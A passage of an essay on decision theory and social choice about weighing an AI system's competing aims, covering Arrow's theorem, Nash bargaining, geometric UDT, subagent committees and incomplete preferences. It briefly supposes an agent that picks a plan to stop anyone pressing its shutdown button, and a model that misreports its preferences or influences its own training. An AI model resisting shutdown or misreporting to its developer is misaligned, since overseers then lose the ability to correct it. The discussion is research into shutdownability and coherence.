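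The proof is short when there are only two aims. Suppose coding ranks tests above the queue, support ranks the queue above tests, and the rule puts tests first. Suppose also that coding ranks documentation last, and that support ranks the queue above documentation. Both aims rank the queue above documentation, so the rule must too. Since the rule puts tests above the queue, it must also put tests above documentation, even if support ranks those two the other way. By independence, the rule must then put tests above documentation whenever coding does. Similar steps extend coding's control to every pair, which makes it a dictator. If the rule had put the queue first, support would have become the dictator instead. A tie between tests and the queue doesn't avoid this result, because the rule would still have to put tests above documentation, and coding's control would spread from that pair until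 it broke the tie.

A points system avoids circles and dictators but breaks independence. Each aim's top option gets 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0. If coding ranks tests first, the queue second and documentation last, while support ranks the queue first, documentation second and tests last, the queue beats tests by 3 points to 2. If coding then moves documentation above the queue, and support moves tests above documentation, tests beat the queue by 3 points to 2, although each aim still ranks those two options in the same order as before.

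Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single decision-maker in 1986, with Goethe's Faust and his two souls as their example. Gregory Kavka argued in 1991 that individual choice may be no less problematic than collective choice, because one person can judge options by several standards that rank them differently.

Arrow's conditions are less compelling inside an agent than in a society. A citizen whose vote never counts has a complaint, but an AI system that always puts coding ahead of support has a strict order of priority, which need not wrong anyone. Arrow's theorem is not an obstacle for a designer who accepts that order, but it still is for one who wants the system to give up a little on coding for a large gain in support, because rankings don't show the size of gains and losses.

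### What could supply a common scale

The usual way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to measure the strength of preferences on a common scale. Utilities derived from lotteries measure strength, but each has its own unit. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds for them if rescaling one utility must not change the combined ranking. Once the units are comparable, a weighted sum meets Arrow's other conditions, and Harsanyi's theorem gives a separate reason to use one.

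Philosophers face the same problem over moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which moral theory is right and each theory has its own scale. One proposal is to stretch or shrink the scales until all the theories have the same spread of values over the available options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show what can go wrong. In their example Abdullah has to choose among four grant applications, and he divides his confidence between two versions of utilitarianism:

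| Application | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets for veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Disease control | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

If we leave out the rat experiments and set each theory's worst option to 0 and its best to 1, disease control scores 0.5 and 0.9, a total of 1.4, while cash transfers score 0 and 1, a total of 1. With the rat experiments included, the first theory's scale runs from −50 to 20, so the differences among the other three applications shrink. Cash transfers now total about 1.86 and disease control about 1.83, so including an application that nobody would fund changes which one wins.

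Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that measuring the spread only over Pareto-optimal options can prevent this. The scale still depends on which options are available, though. If a support task offers only trivial improvements today, equalizing the spread makes the best of them count as much as the largest available gain in coding. If the options are different tomorrow, the system's exchange rate between support and coding would change too.

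In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins measures options by how much a person would desire each one supposing that a given theory were true, rather than by how much value the theory assigns to it. These desires all belong to one person, so she may be able to compare them on a common scale. An AI system could use the same method if it had overall desires that covered both coding and support. But such a system would already have a common scale for the two, and whether it has one is what we are trying to find out.

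### Nash bargaining

In 1950 John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation that works without a common scale. It needs a fallback, the result that the parties get if they fail to agree. Let d₁ and d₂ be their utilities at the fallback. Among the policies that leave neither party worse off than that, the rule selects the one with the highest product of gains:

(U₁(π) − d₁) × (U₂(π) − d₂).

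The restriction matters because two losses also multiply to a positive number. If either party gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule favours policies that give something to both.

In the shared-hour example, a natural fallback is (1, 1), the result when the system judges each choice by the task at hand. Releasing both hours raises each utility by 2, so the product of the gains is 4. The results (4, 0) and (0, 4) each leave one utility below its fallback. Mixing in some chance of (4, 0) reduces the product, since it lowers the support utility by three times as much as it raises the coding utility.

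If we multiply the coding utility by 10, the fallback becomes (10, 1) and releasing both hours gives (30, 3), so the product of the gains over the fallback is 20 × 2 = 40. Every other product also grows tenfold, so the order of the policies stays the same. Under the same change, the policy with the highest plain sum of utilities changed to (40, 0). Adding a constant to a utility doesn't affect the products, because the constant cancels when we subtract the fallback.

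Nash's rule escapes Arrow's theorem by breaking his independence condition. How it orders two policies depends on the utilities of a third result, the fallback. (Bargaining theorists also speak of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they mean that removing options the parties didn't choose leaves their choice unchanged, which is true of Nash's rule with a fixed fallback.)

The bargain ends at a Pareto-optimal policy, so if policies can be mixed, that policy maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Weighting each party's utility by 1 divided by its gain always works. If coding and support each gain 2, their weights are equal. If coding's utility is rescaled so that its gain is 20, its weight falls to a tenth of support's, which cancels the rescaling. These weights result from the bargain and would differ with a different set of options.

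Bargaining would also produce other results from a different fallback. When two companies negotiate, the fallback is whatever happens if they walk away. An agent's aims bargain only metaphorically, so they have no equivalent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available result for each party, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each party gets its way with a probability equal to one's credence, or degree of belief, in it. If we take (4, 0) as the fallback because the system already puts coding first, no policy is better for coding, and the bargain stays at (4, 0). The choice of fallback therefore partly determines how the aims are weighed against each other, as an exchange rate would have done.

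Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also let credences affect the bargain, by raising each party's gain to the power of its credence. This reduces an unlikely theory's influence but doesn't remove it. Suppose one party has a credence of 99% and the other 1%. Option A raises them above the fallback by 1,001 and 1, and option B by 1,000 and 2. The bargain selects B because, even with an exponent of 0.01, doubling the second party's gain outweighs reducing the first party's by a thousandth. The first party has little power to secure A if the fallback is terrible for it.

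### Geometric UDT

Demski's essay *Geometric UDT* applies Nash's rule to an agent that doesn't know what it should value. Demski wanted to reconcile updateless decision theory (UDT) with learning what people want. In his example, people value either rainbows or puppies, each with a probability of one half, and a powerful machine will soon find out which. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and one full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The best policy is to find out and then make what people want, which is worth 95 on average.

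The policy changes if each hypothesis also values what the machine would have done if the other hypothesis had been true. Always making rainbows is now worth ½ · (100 + 100) = 100, always making puppies is worth 90, and making what people want is still worth 95. An updateless machine would therefore fill the universe with rainbows even after learning that people wanted puppies.

Geometric UDT splits the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before any observation, into hypotheses and treats each one as a party to a bargain. The fallback is what an updateful agent would do, and the agent adopts the policy with the highest product of gains over that fallback. In the example, the fallback is to make what people want, which is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows would change these values to 200 and 0, and the bargain excludes this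 policy because the puppy hypothesis would lose 90. No mixture of policies improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, so the machine continues to make what people want.

A commenter objected that if the value under each hypothesis doesn't depend on which universe is real, the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds describe what people value. If people instead have one set of true values but don't know which, he prefers a policy that does better than making only rainbows if those values turn out to favor puppies. The two disagree about whether an agent should maximize its best estimate of value or guarantee some value under every hypothesis it takes seriously.

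In counterfactual mugging, geometric UDT can treat heads and tails as the two hypotheses. An updateful agent refuses to pay, so the fallback is zero under both. A policy of paying would yield −$100 under tails and $10,000 under heads. The tails payoff is below the fallback, so a geometric UDT agent also refuses, even though paying is worth $4,950 on average under the prior.

The symmetric version combines two muggings in opposite directions on the same coin. If the agent pays on both results, it gains $9,900 under each hypothesis. The product of the gains is 9,900², about 98 million, compared with zero if it refuses both. Paying on only one result would again produce a loss under one hypothesis, so the agent pays on both.

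Whether the agent pays in the single mugging depends on how it splits its prior. If it has no doubt about what to care about, and cares about money equally after heads and after tails, a single hypothesis covers both results. Under that hypothesis, a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, so the agent pays. Geometric UDT is therefore updateless when the agent is certain about its values. The agent behaves updatefully in the single mugging only when it treats the two results as parties with separate interests.

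When the bargain can raise every party above the fallback, the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, so by the complete class theorem it is also the best policy under some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior and distinguishes it from the honest prior, which is what the agent believed at the start. An agent using the honest prior may ignore a hypothesis no matter what evidence it sees. A commenter on his earlier essay, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, added that a bargained probability might depend on the stakes. Parties that agree to trade $100 for $10,000 once may not agree to repeat the trade without limit.

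Geometric UDT fails when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite utilities. Any gain under one is an equal loss under the other, so both gains, and therefore their product, are zero for every admissible policy. The agent is then indifferent between the fallback and a policy that is better under all the other hypotheses. This problem could arise in an AI system if one context favoured long answers and another favoured short ones to the same degree. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no Pareto improvement exists. Demski suggests that the policy might then only need to be Pareto-optimal for some coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values.

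### One decision at a time or all together

If the agent considers the two opposite muggings separately, it refuses both, since each has a loser. It accepts them only as a package. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the same dependence in the case of Jenny, who gives equal credence to two moral theories. She has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between spending a budget on preventing human extinction and spending it on homeless people. The first theory mildly favours killing one and strongly favours preventing extinction. The second strongly favours letting two die and mildly favours the homeless. Their values are:

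| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, with the worst result for each theory as the fallback, she tosses a fair coin both times, and each theory expects 0. If she bargains over both choices together, the fallback is (−10, −10). Letting two die while preventing extinction then gives each theory a gain of 19 over the fallback, for a product of 19 × 19 = 361, compared with 10 × 10 = 100 for the two coin tosses. Each theory gives way on the question it cares less about and gets 9 instead of 0.

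The shared-hour example has the same structure. Bargaining over the coding task alone, with (0, 0) as the fallback, leads to a coin toss between keeping the hour and releasing it, which adds (0.5, 1.5) on average. The support task adds (1.5, 0.5) in the same way, for a total of (2, 2). A single bargain over both hours yields (3, 3). A system can therefore fail the Pareto test even with a bargain between its aims at every decision point, if each bargain covers only one choice.

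Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious fault. Nobody can bargain over every decision of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping of decisions seems arbitrary. A fixed weighted sum avoids this problem when the choices' effects are additive, because the best action at each point is also part of the best overall policy.

Bargaining again at each choice also conflicts with having one utility function. An agent that does this can strictly prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to either outcome, as in the coding task. This preference violates independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Demski's agent avoids the violation by bargaining once, over its whole policy, and applying the resulting weights to every decision.

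Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have another worry about how Nash's rule favors coin tosses. Someone torn between a poverty charity and an animal welfare charity may want to split her budget. If each additional dollar to a charity does as much good as the last, Nash's rule rates a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole budget exactly as good as splitting it, and they doubt that she would agree. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of the weighted sum is better than Nash's rule. That version equalizes the theories' spreads over the available options, so its exchange rates between theories still depend on which options are available.

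### Weights that depend on the action

One might deliberately let the weights vary with the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent should trust a moral theory less where it is hard to apply. For example, a small robot should put less trust in a theory that judges acts by their consequences when it must quickly predict distant consequences. They show that varying the weights this way can violate the weak Pareto principle, under which an agent must rank one action above another if all its theories do.

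In their example a firefighting robot called FROBO can save either a store of insulin in the left-hand room of a hospital or a patient in the right-hand room. The country is under blockade, and FROBO predicts that the insulin will save many lives. One of its theories calculates consequences for every act. The other follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise, and it has a rule in favour of saving the patient. Both prefer the left-hand room:

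| | Left: value | Left: adjusted credence | Right: value | Right: adjusted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory that always calculates | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Theory with a rule | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The credences start at 0.6 and 0.4. Szabo and Modgil multiply a credence by 0.1 wherever the theory's verdict rests on a calculation that FROBO can't do reliably, then rescale the two credences for each room so that they add up to 1. In the left-hand room both verdicts rest on such calculations, so the rescaling restores the original credences. In the right-hand room only one verdict does, so the rescaling raises the other theory's credence. As a result, FROBO goes right, although both theories rank the left-hand room higher.

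The reversal happens because the weights differ between the two actions. If FROBO used 0.6 and 0.4 for both rooms, left would win by 2.2 to 1.2, and with 0.13 and 0.87 it would win by 3.61 to 2.61. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined figures. Departments at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted women at higher rates than men, but men had the higher admission rate overall because more women applied to the departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation isn't a fault, and that social choice theory may need different standards where context matters.

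Szabo and Modgil's method needs a meaningful zero on each theory's scale as well as a common unit, and choices between lotteries don't provide that zero. Adding 10 to both of the first theory's values changes none of its preferences, but the left-hand room now totals 8.2 and the right-hand room about 3.9, so FROBO goes left. If both actions had the same weights, the added constant would raise both totals equally.

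FROBO could instead apply its doubts to the forecast about the blockade. Both theories value the insulin highly because of this same unreliable forecast, so their agreement resembles Mongin's spurious unanimity. If FROBO trusted the forecast less, it could lower the insulin's value under both theories. The theories might then no longer agree on the left-hand room, and FROBO could save the patient without overriding a unanimous preference.

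## Agents that act like a committee

A system with several aims might avoid waste without ever settling how to weigh them, by accepting only changes that set back none of its aims. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent of this kind choosing pizza. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and a pizza with both to a pizza with one. But it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

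The agent has incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. An indifferent agent would swap the two pizzas back and forth as long as swapping cost nothing, and if either pizza were improved even slightly, it would choose that one. When a pair is unranked, a small improvement to one option may not settle the choice. Elliott Thornley, whose work on shutting down AI systems relies on incomplete preferences, gives the example of a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may leave her just as undecided, even though she would always take the egg with the dollar over the egg alone.

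If the pizza agent had a single utility function with a small penalty for each trade, it might refuse to swap pepperoni for a slightly better mushroom pizza, or the reverse. It would also refuse any other improvement worth less than the penalty, such as one more slice of pepperoni. If it accepts every improvement of that kind but still refuses to swap one type of pizza for a slightly better one of the other, a trading penalty doesn't explain its choices.

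### A veto for every member

Wentworth models the agent as a committee that changes its pizza only when every member agrees. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. Their utilities, written as a pair, are (0, 0) for cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for a pizza with both. Neither member objects to replacing cheese with another pizza, since that lowers neither number. Replacing pepperoni with mushroom lowers the first number, so the pepperoni member vetoes it. The committee therefore accepts Pareto improvements, which are changes that help at least one member and hurt neither.

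We could instead give the agent a single list of numbers, such as 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. This list agrees with every preference the agent has, but so does a list that swaps the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom. Each list predicts a trade the agent refuses.

Wentworth shows that a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided the preferences contain no cycles. The smallest such committee has as many members as the preferences have dimensions, which is two in the pizza example. The members are a way of describing the choices and need not exist as separate parts inside the agent.

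Wentworth's argument covers only outcomes that are certain, and he called the extension to uncertainty a wide-open problem. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, gives a related result for choice under uncertainty. Without the completeness axiom, the rest of a standard set of axioms implies that an agent's preferences are represented by a set of expected utilities instead of just one. Nau's axioms don't cover preferences that depend on the agent's history, which Wentworth also wanted to include.

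### The market analogy

Wentworth's main example of such a committee is a financial market. Each trader accepts only trades that leave her no worse off, and outsiders can't easily take money from the market as a whole. Yet the market may have no utility function, because what it holds depends on which traders are rich. After a boom that enriches bold traders, the market will hold riskier shares than it would after a slump that enriches cautious ones, even if prices are the same. The distribution of wealth is therefore a hidden state. Traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market keeps whichever distribution it has, much as the pizza agent keeps its topping.

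The same method handles a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when she comes from Washington, and Boston to New York when she comes from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states according to where the traveller came from. She has no preference between these two states, since she can't move from one to the other. Like other ways of redescribing outcomes, this works for any behaviour that depends on history, so it explains little unless something in the system records the route.

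Wentworth took it as established in economics that markets in general have no single utility function. A commenter who had searched the literature with a colleague found no general proof of this, only a paper ruling out one restricted form of function. The commenter also thought that when economists say a market has no "representative agent", they mean that its overall preferences don't resemble those of a typical participant, rather than that it has no utility function.

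### Contracts that remove the veto

Wentworth later withdrew the claim that the committee wastes nothing, after Nate Soares persuaded him in a conversation that forms the basis of *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth's model had let traders swap goods but not sign contracts about future swaps. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that contracts change the result.

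Their example has two people choosing a pizza together, but its numbers work equally well for an AI system with a coding aim and a support aim. Suppose the system can divide a server between them in three ways:

| Option | Coding utility | Support utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A+ | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

A+ ranks above A on both aims, while B is unranked against either. We can't describe this with one utility function by treating unranked options as ties, because A and A+ would then both have the same utility as B, and so the same utility as each other, even though A+ ranks higher on both aims.

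Suppose that half the time the system has A and is offered only a switch to B. The other half of the time it has B and is offered only a switch to A+. The coding aim vetoes the switch to B, which would lower its utility from 2 to 1, and the support aim vetoes the switch to A+, which would lower its utility from 3 to 2. The system therefore ends with A half the time and B half the time, for an average utility of 1.5 for coding and 2 for support. If both aims agreed in advance to give up these vetoes, the system would end with B half the time and A+ half the time, raising the averages to 2 for coding and 2.5 for support. This contract would also make the system's preferences complete, with A+ ranked above B and B above A.

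Giving up both vetoes entirely can leave one aim worse off when one offer is more common. Suppose the system starts with B three times out of four. Without a contract, the averages are 1.25 for coding and 2.5 for support. If both vetoes were gone, coding would rise to 2.5 but support would fall to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. If the support aim gives up its veto with a probability of only 1/3, the system leaves B as often as it arrives there, so the only overall change is that A+ replaces A a quarter of the time. The averages then rise to 1.5 for coding and 2.75 for support.

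The argument that committees tend to become single maximizers has four steps:

1. A system with preferences like those over A, A+ and B refuses some trades that would together benefit all its aims.
2. A contract between the aims, made before the trades begin, would secure this benefit.
3. The system, or whatever shapes it, will adopt such a contract.
4. The process stops only when no three options are related in the way that A, A+ and B are. Any unranked options that remain then behave like ties, so a utility function fits the preferences.

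Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument for others to make rigorous, and they list several weak points. If two members expect different offers, there may be no lottery that suits both, although bets between them might help. Bargaining over the contract may also fail. Finally, the members look only one step ahead when they trade but plan far ahead when they sign the contract. That would be strange in a single agent, but it makes sense if the planning comes from a designer, evolution or a training process.

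Some trades are also irreversible. A commenter imagined two people on a desert island and a rescue boat with room for one. Whoever gives up the place can't expect a later trade to make up for it, so the commenter expected the two to fight rather than agree on a contract. Another commenter offered a partial answer, arguing that if nobody will ever offer A+ for B, the system loses nothing by being ready to refuse that trade, and a utility function may fit all the trades it actually faces.

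### Refusing anything worse than what one gave up

Thornley denies the first step. Suppose the system has A and knows that it will be offered B and, if it accepts, A+. A committee that looks only at the next trade refuses B and keeps (2, 1), although it could have had (3, 2). Thornley agrees that this is a waste, but he blames the choice rule rather than the incomplete preferences. A system that looks ahead compares three results: (2, 1) if it keeps A, (1, 3) if it takes B and stops, and (3, 2) if it goes on to A+. The last is better than the first for both aims, so the system accepts B. It may then keep B or move to A+, since neither is better for both aims.

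A sequence of trades can also leave the system worse off. Let A− be slightly worse than A, say (1.5, 0.5). A− is unranked against B, so a careless system might trade A for B and then B for A−, ending with less for both aims than it started with. Under Thornley's policy, the system never chooses an option worse than one it turned down earlier, so after giving up A it refuses A−. This never requires it to act against its preferences, because it didn't prefer A− to B. Thornley assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the system knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

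A system that can't foresee the trades may still end up with A when it could have had A+. But it doesn't know it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley concludes that incomplete preferences are stable in both cases. A far-sighted designer might still complete the preferences of a short-sighted system, and Thornley accepts that ordinary training might do so too. But then the designer or the training would be changing the system, whereas the usual coherence argument is that advanced agents would reform themselves.

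Even a far-sighted designer may gain nothing by completing the preferences. Suppose a short-sighted system must choose between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In the first, choosing B leads to an offer of A+. In the second, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, a slightly better version of B. The system misses an improvement if it chooses A in the first situation or B in the second, so it has a 50% chance of missing one whatever it does. If the situations instead have chances of 60% and 40%, the designer can reduce the chance of a miss to 40% by making the system always choose B. Teaching the system to look ahead would reduce that chance to zero without completing its preferences.

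This dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems safe to switch off. A system that prefers to shut down earlier or later might try to bring about shutdown or resist it. He proposes training systems to leave outcomes with different shutdown times unranked, so that they won't use resources to change the time. If capable systems tend to complete their preferences, this protection could disappear.

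### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) formalised the defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen. Under his rule for choosing between whole plans, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now, removes any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier point, and picks any plan that remains.

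He proves that this rule makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable, even when they are uncertain about what will happen. The proofs assume that the agent's preferences stay the same, that it has definite probabilities and finitely many plans, and that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. For agents that choose the best plan afresh at each step, the proof also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof for agents that reason backwards from their final choices doesn't need this assumption, so it covers some decision problems that involve predictors.

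An agent might avoid waste in this way and still end up acting as though its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. Suppose that on Monday the system chooses between B and an option C worth (4, 2.5), and that on Tuesday it chooses between B and A+. The options on each day are unranked, and the utilities of the two days add up:

| Monday | Tuesday | Total (coding, support) |
|---|---|---|
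| C | A+ | (7, 4.5) |
| C | B | (5, 5.5) |
| B | B | (2, 6) |
| B | A+ | (4, 5) |

Choosing B and then A+ is worse for both aims than choosing C and then B. A system that follows Petersen's rule and knows about both days must therefore choose B on Tuesday if it chose B on Monday, although it doesn't prefer B to A+. Each of the other three plans maximizes some weighted sum, as we would expect from the weighted-sum theorem, so once the system has settled on a plan, its choices look like those of a single maximizer. The weight on coding is at most 1/7 for B on both days, between 1/7 and 1/3 for C and then B, and at least 1/3 for C and then A+.

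In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth made this objection in general terms. He said the preferences still become complete under the rule, but all at once, when the agent picks its plan. Petersen replied that what matters is which plans were acceptable at the start. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water and might go to the water if given the same choice again.

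Wentworth answered that when it comes to shutdown, he cares about what the agent does. An agent might start by choosing a plan that prevents anyone from pressing the shutdown button, and then carry it out. Petersen agreed that his rule alone wouldn't make a system safe to switch off, and pointed out that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements.

A tester can distinguish the two descriptions by starting the system from the same position many times. If the system wastes nothing in any one run but different runs require different weights, no single utility function describes it. This could easily happen with a language model, because it starts afresh with every conversation. The runs together may then waste something. Suppose one conversation follows the plan worth (2, 6) and another follows the plan worth (7, 4.5), which total (9, 10.5). If both had followed the plan worth (5, 5.5), the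 total would have been (10, 11). Neither conversation contains a mistake by Petersen's standard, but a developer who adds up the results would want to change the model.

Petersen also considers agents that discover choices they hadn't foreseen. If no new outcomes become available, the agent's freedom to choose among acceptable outcomes doesn't shrink. New outcomes can shrink it, but only up to a limit. If the outcomes can be sorted into groups so that the agent can compare any two in the same group and none in different groups, at least one outcome per group stays open. For example, with A and A+ in one group and B in another, the agent can always choose either A+ or B. The theorems on unforeseen choices don't cover chance events. For choices the agent does foresee, Petersen relies on the conceptual argument about the mule to argue against trammelling and doesn't give a proof.

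### Pressure from inside and outside

A system that could keep incomplete or conflicting preferences might still not keep them. Grace thinks that incoherence creates pressure towards coherence, and that this pressure acts inside the system even when its behaviour looks fine. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting in the car together. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

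The second couple acts like a committee whose members have vetoes. Grace also describes a system that trades too readily. An assistant offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for one with added morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up everything but the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. If the assistant's goals are for its owner to have a good membership and more money, and it only weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change by its own standards, even though an observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence.

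Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. The system may reform itself, designers or selection may favour more coherent systems, and coherent systems may outcompete others. She develops only the first in detail. It requires a system that has something like preferences, can notice the conflict and can do something about it. She also points out that people have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument therefore supports a tendency towards coherence, but it doesn't show how strong that tendency is or how far it would go.

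In shard theory, by contrast, values depend on context, so a programmer's concern for tidy code may affect her strongly at work and hardly at all at dinner. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* includes a remark by Alex Turner, one of the theory's originators, that utility is a measuring stick for situations where it helps. Someone who cares about dogs and diamonds can use it to avoid wasting resources that could have brought her more of either, without acquiring a single utility function that applies in every context.

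In a reply below the essay, its pseudonymous author also criticizes Wentworth's committee as a model of people, because the committee's members have fixed utilities, whereas people's preferences change over time and vary in strength with context. The author describes the essay itself as speculation and asks for experiments on whether systems become more coherent with further training.

One commenter thought that a sufficiently intelligent system would replace its many contextual influences with something closer to a utility function to get more of what it wants. Another expected agents to resolve the conflicts they notice and care about, but not to become maximizers in every context, because their present values wouldn't favour such a change. A third pointed out that an agent could keep its own values unchanged and still build a separate system that maximizes one function.

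In the shared-hour example, contextual values would lead the system to keep both hours. If it noticed the result, it could agree to release them without needing a global utility function to weigh coding against support. But if it kept removing waste across all its contexts together, its overall policy would come to fit a weighted sum. The two views differ most over how many conflicts a system notices and how many it can fix at once.

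In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales favours using several kinds of model for advanced AI. He adds that formally modelling a system's decision procedure can matter less than clarifying what sort of goals, if any, the system is likely to develop.

### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, thinks a theory of agents should treat internal conflict as normal. He calls his picture coalitional agency. In it, an agent consists of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, and these consist of still smaller ones. He presents it as a rough sketch.

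He objects that a weighted sum gives the members no lasting protection. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every extra cake as much as the one before, and they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the higher weight gets every cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the cakes, so the slightest incentive could make it give them all to one person. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose utility counts, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement.

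Ngo proposes that the members bargain over a procedure for making decisions, because nobody can foresee every decision. He wants each member to do best by following the procedure honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Members might also vote, take turns at random, or each control one kind of decision. For a larger agent, he suggests betting markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose actions and votes to settle values. Decision procedures in general have no beliefs or goals of their own, but here the market prices would serve as the agent's beliefs and the vote results as its goals. He admits that procedures which reward honesty are hard to design and reason about.

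A commenter replied that two merging AI systems would reject a merger if another one offered both of them more, so they would choose a point on the Pareto frontier, where neither can do better without the other doing worse. The mergers that reach this frontier are exactly those that produce a single expected-utility maximizer. If the frontier is curved at the chosen point, one set of weights on the two systems' utility functions picks out that point. If it is flat there, as with the cakes, the systems can toss a coin to decide which maximizer to become. On this view, bargaining determines which point they choose but gives them no reason to remain a coalition.

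Another commenter argued that the cake example looks bad only because it leaves out costs. Suppose a dollar buys three cakes for Alice or one for Bob on half of all days, and one for Alice or three for Bob on the other half. If they split each dollar equally, each gets one cake a day on average. If they always buy for whoever is cheaper to supply that day, each gets 1.5. Maximizing a sum with equal weights leads to this second policy, and both should be glad to accept it before they know which days are coming.

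Ngo agreed with these points for ideal bargainers but thought the deal would fail under ordinary conditions. Each party would have a reason to misstate how hard it is to supply her with cake, and a party who learned that she would get no more cake would have a reason to back out. These problems are serious for separate AI systems that have private information and can leave the deal. They are less serious for the coding and support aims of one language model if its developer can retrain both together, since neither aim is a separate party that could leave. They would return if an aim could influence its own training, or if the model misreported its preferences when the developer tried to measure them.

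## Whether one trained objective can produce several utilities

A developer who retrains a model's coding and support behaviour together usually does so with a single number. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes well-scored behaviour more likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the usual objective for language models as the expected reward for an answer, averaged over the training questions. (They also include a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, but drop it when a program can check the answers.) If we group the questions by context, the objective becomes

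J(π) = f₁·R₁(π) + f₂·R₂(π) + …

Here f₁ is the share of training questions in context 1, and R₁(π) is the average reward that policy π earns on them. A system trained on one such number may not have a single utility function.

### Contexts that don't affect each other

Suppose the policy can differ freely between contexts, and nothing the system does in one context changes its reward in another. Then R₁ depends only on behaviour in context 1, R₂ only on behaviour in context 2, and likewise for the rest. The sum is highest when each term is as high as possible, so training that maximizes J maximizes each reward separately. This holds for any nonzero frequencies, because multiplying R₁ by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour in context 1 earns the most.

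The student who submits the same program to a review tool and a tutoring tool is a case of this. Let the reward in review be 1 for "fixed", the reward in tutoring be 1 for "spared", and let each spare hour of computing time add 0.1 in both. In review, "fixed" with no hour left earns 1 and "spared" with an hour left earns 0.1, so the system learns to pay the hour. In tutoring it learns to pay an hour for the opposite result. No single utility function over results and leftover hours describes this behaviour, yet it has the highest possible average reward. The developer could have chosen any other pair of rewards, so one trained objective is compatible with any set of per-context utilities. (J is itself a single function, but only because it takes the context as an input.)

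This kind of training also doesn't determine how much the system would give up in one context to gain in another. The system never has to choose between coding and support during training, so two models could both reach the highest possible average and still make opposite choices when a user asks them to sacrifice some of one for the other.

### Limited capacity

In practice one network handles all the contexts, and each update can change behaviour in several of them. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies simulated agents that face different local situations but learn and act through the same network. Their experiences go into one shared store, and updates to the network combine signals from the whole population, "coupling all agents through one shared network".

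Frequencies start to matter when the network can't fit every context. In the earlier example of blunt and gentle comments, bluntness raises professionals' correction rate from 70% to 90% and lowers beginners' from 70% to 40%. A network that can't tell the two groups apart has to use one tone for both. If professionals make up a share f of the users, bluntness leads to more corrections when

0.2·f > 0.3·(1 − f),

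which means when f is above 60%. If the developer doubles the reward for a professional's correction, the threshold falls to about 43%. Frequency times reward size now acts as a weight, and the trained policy maximizes a weighted sum.

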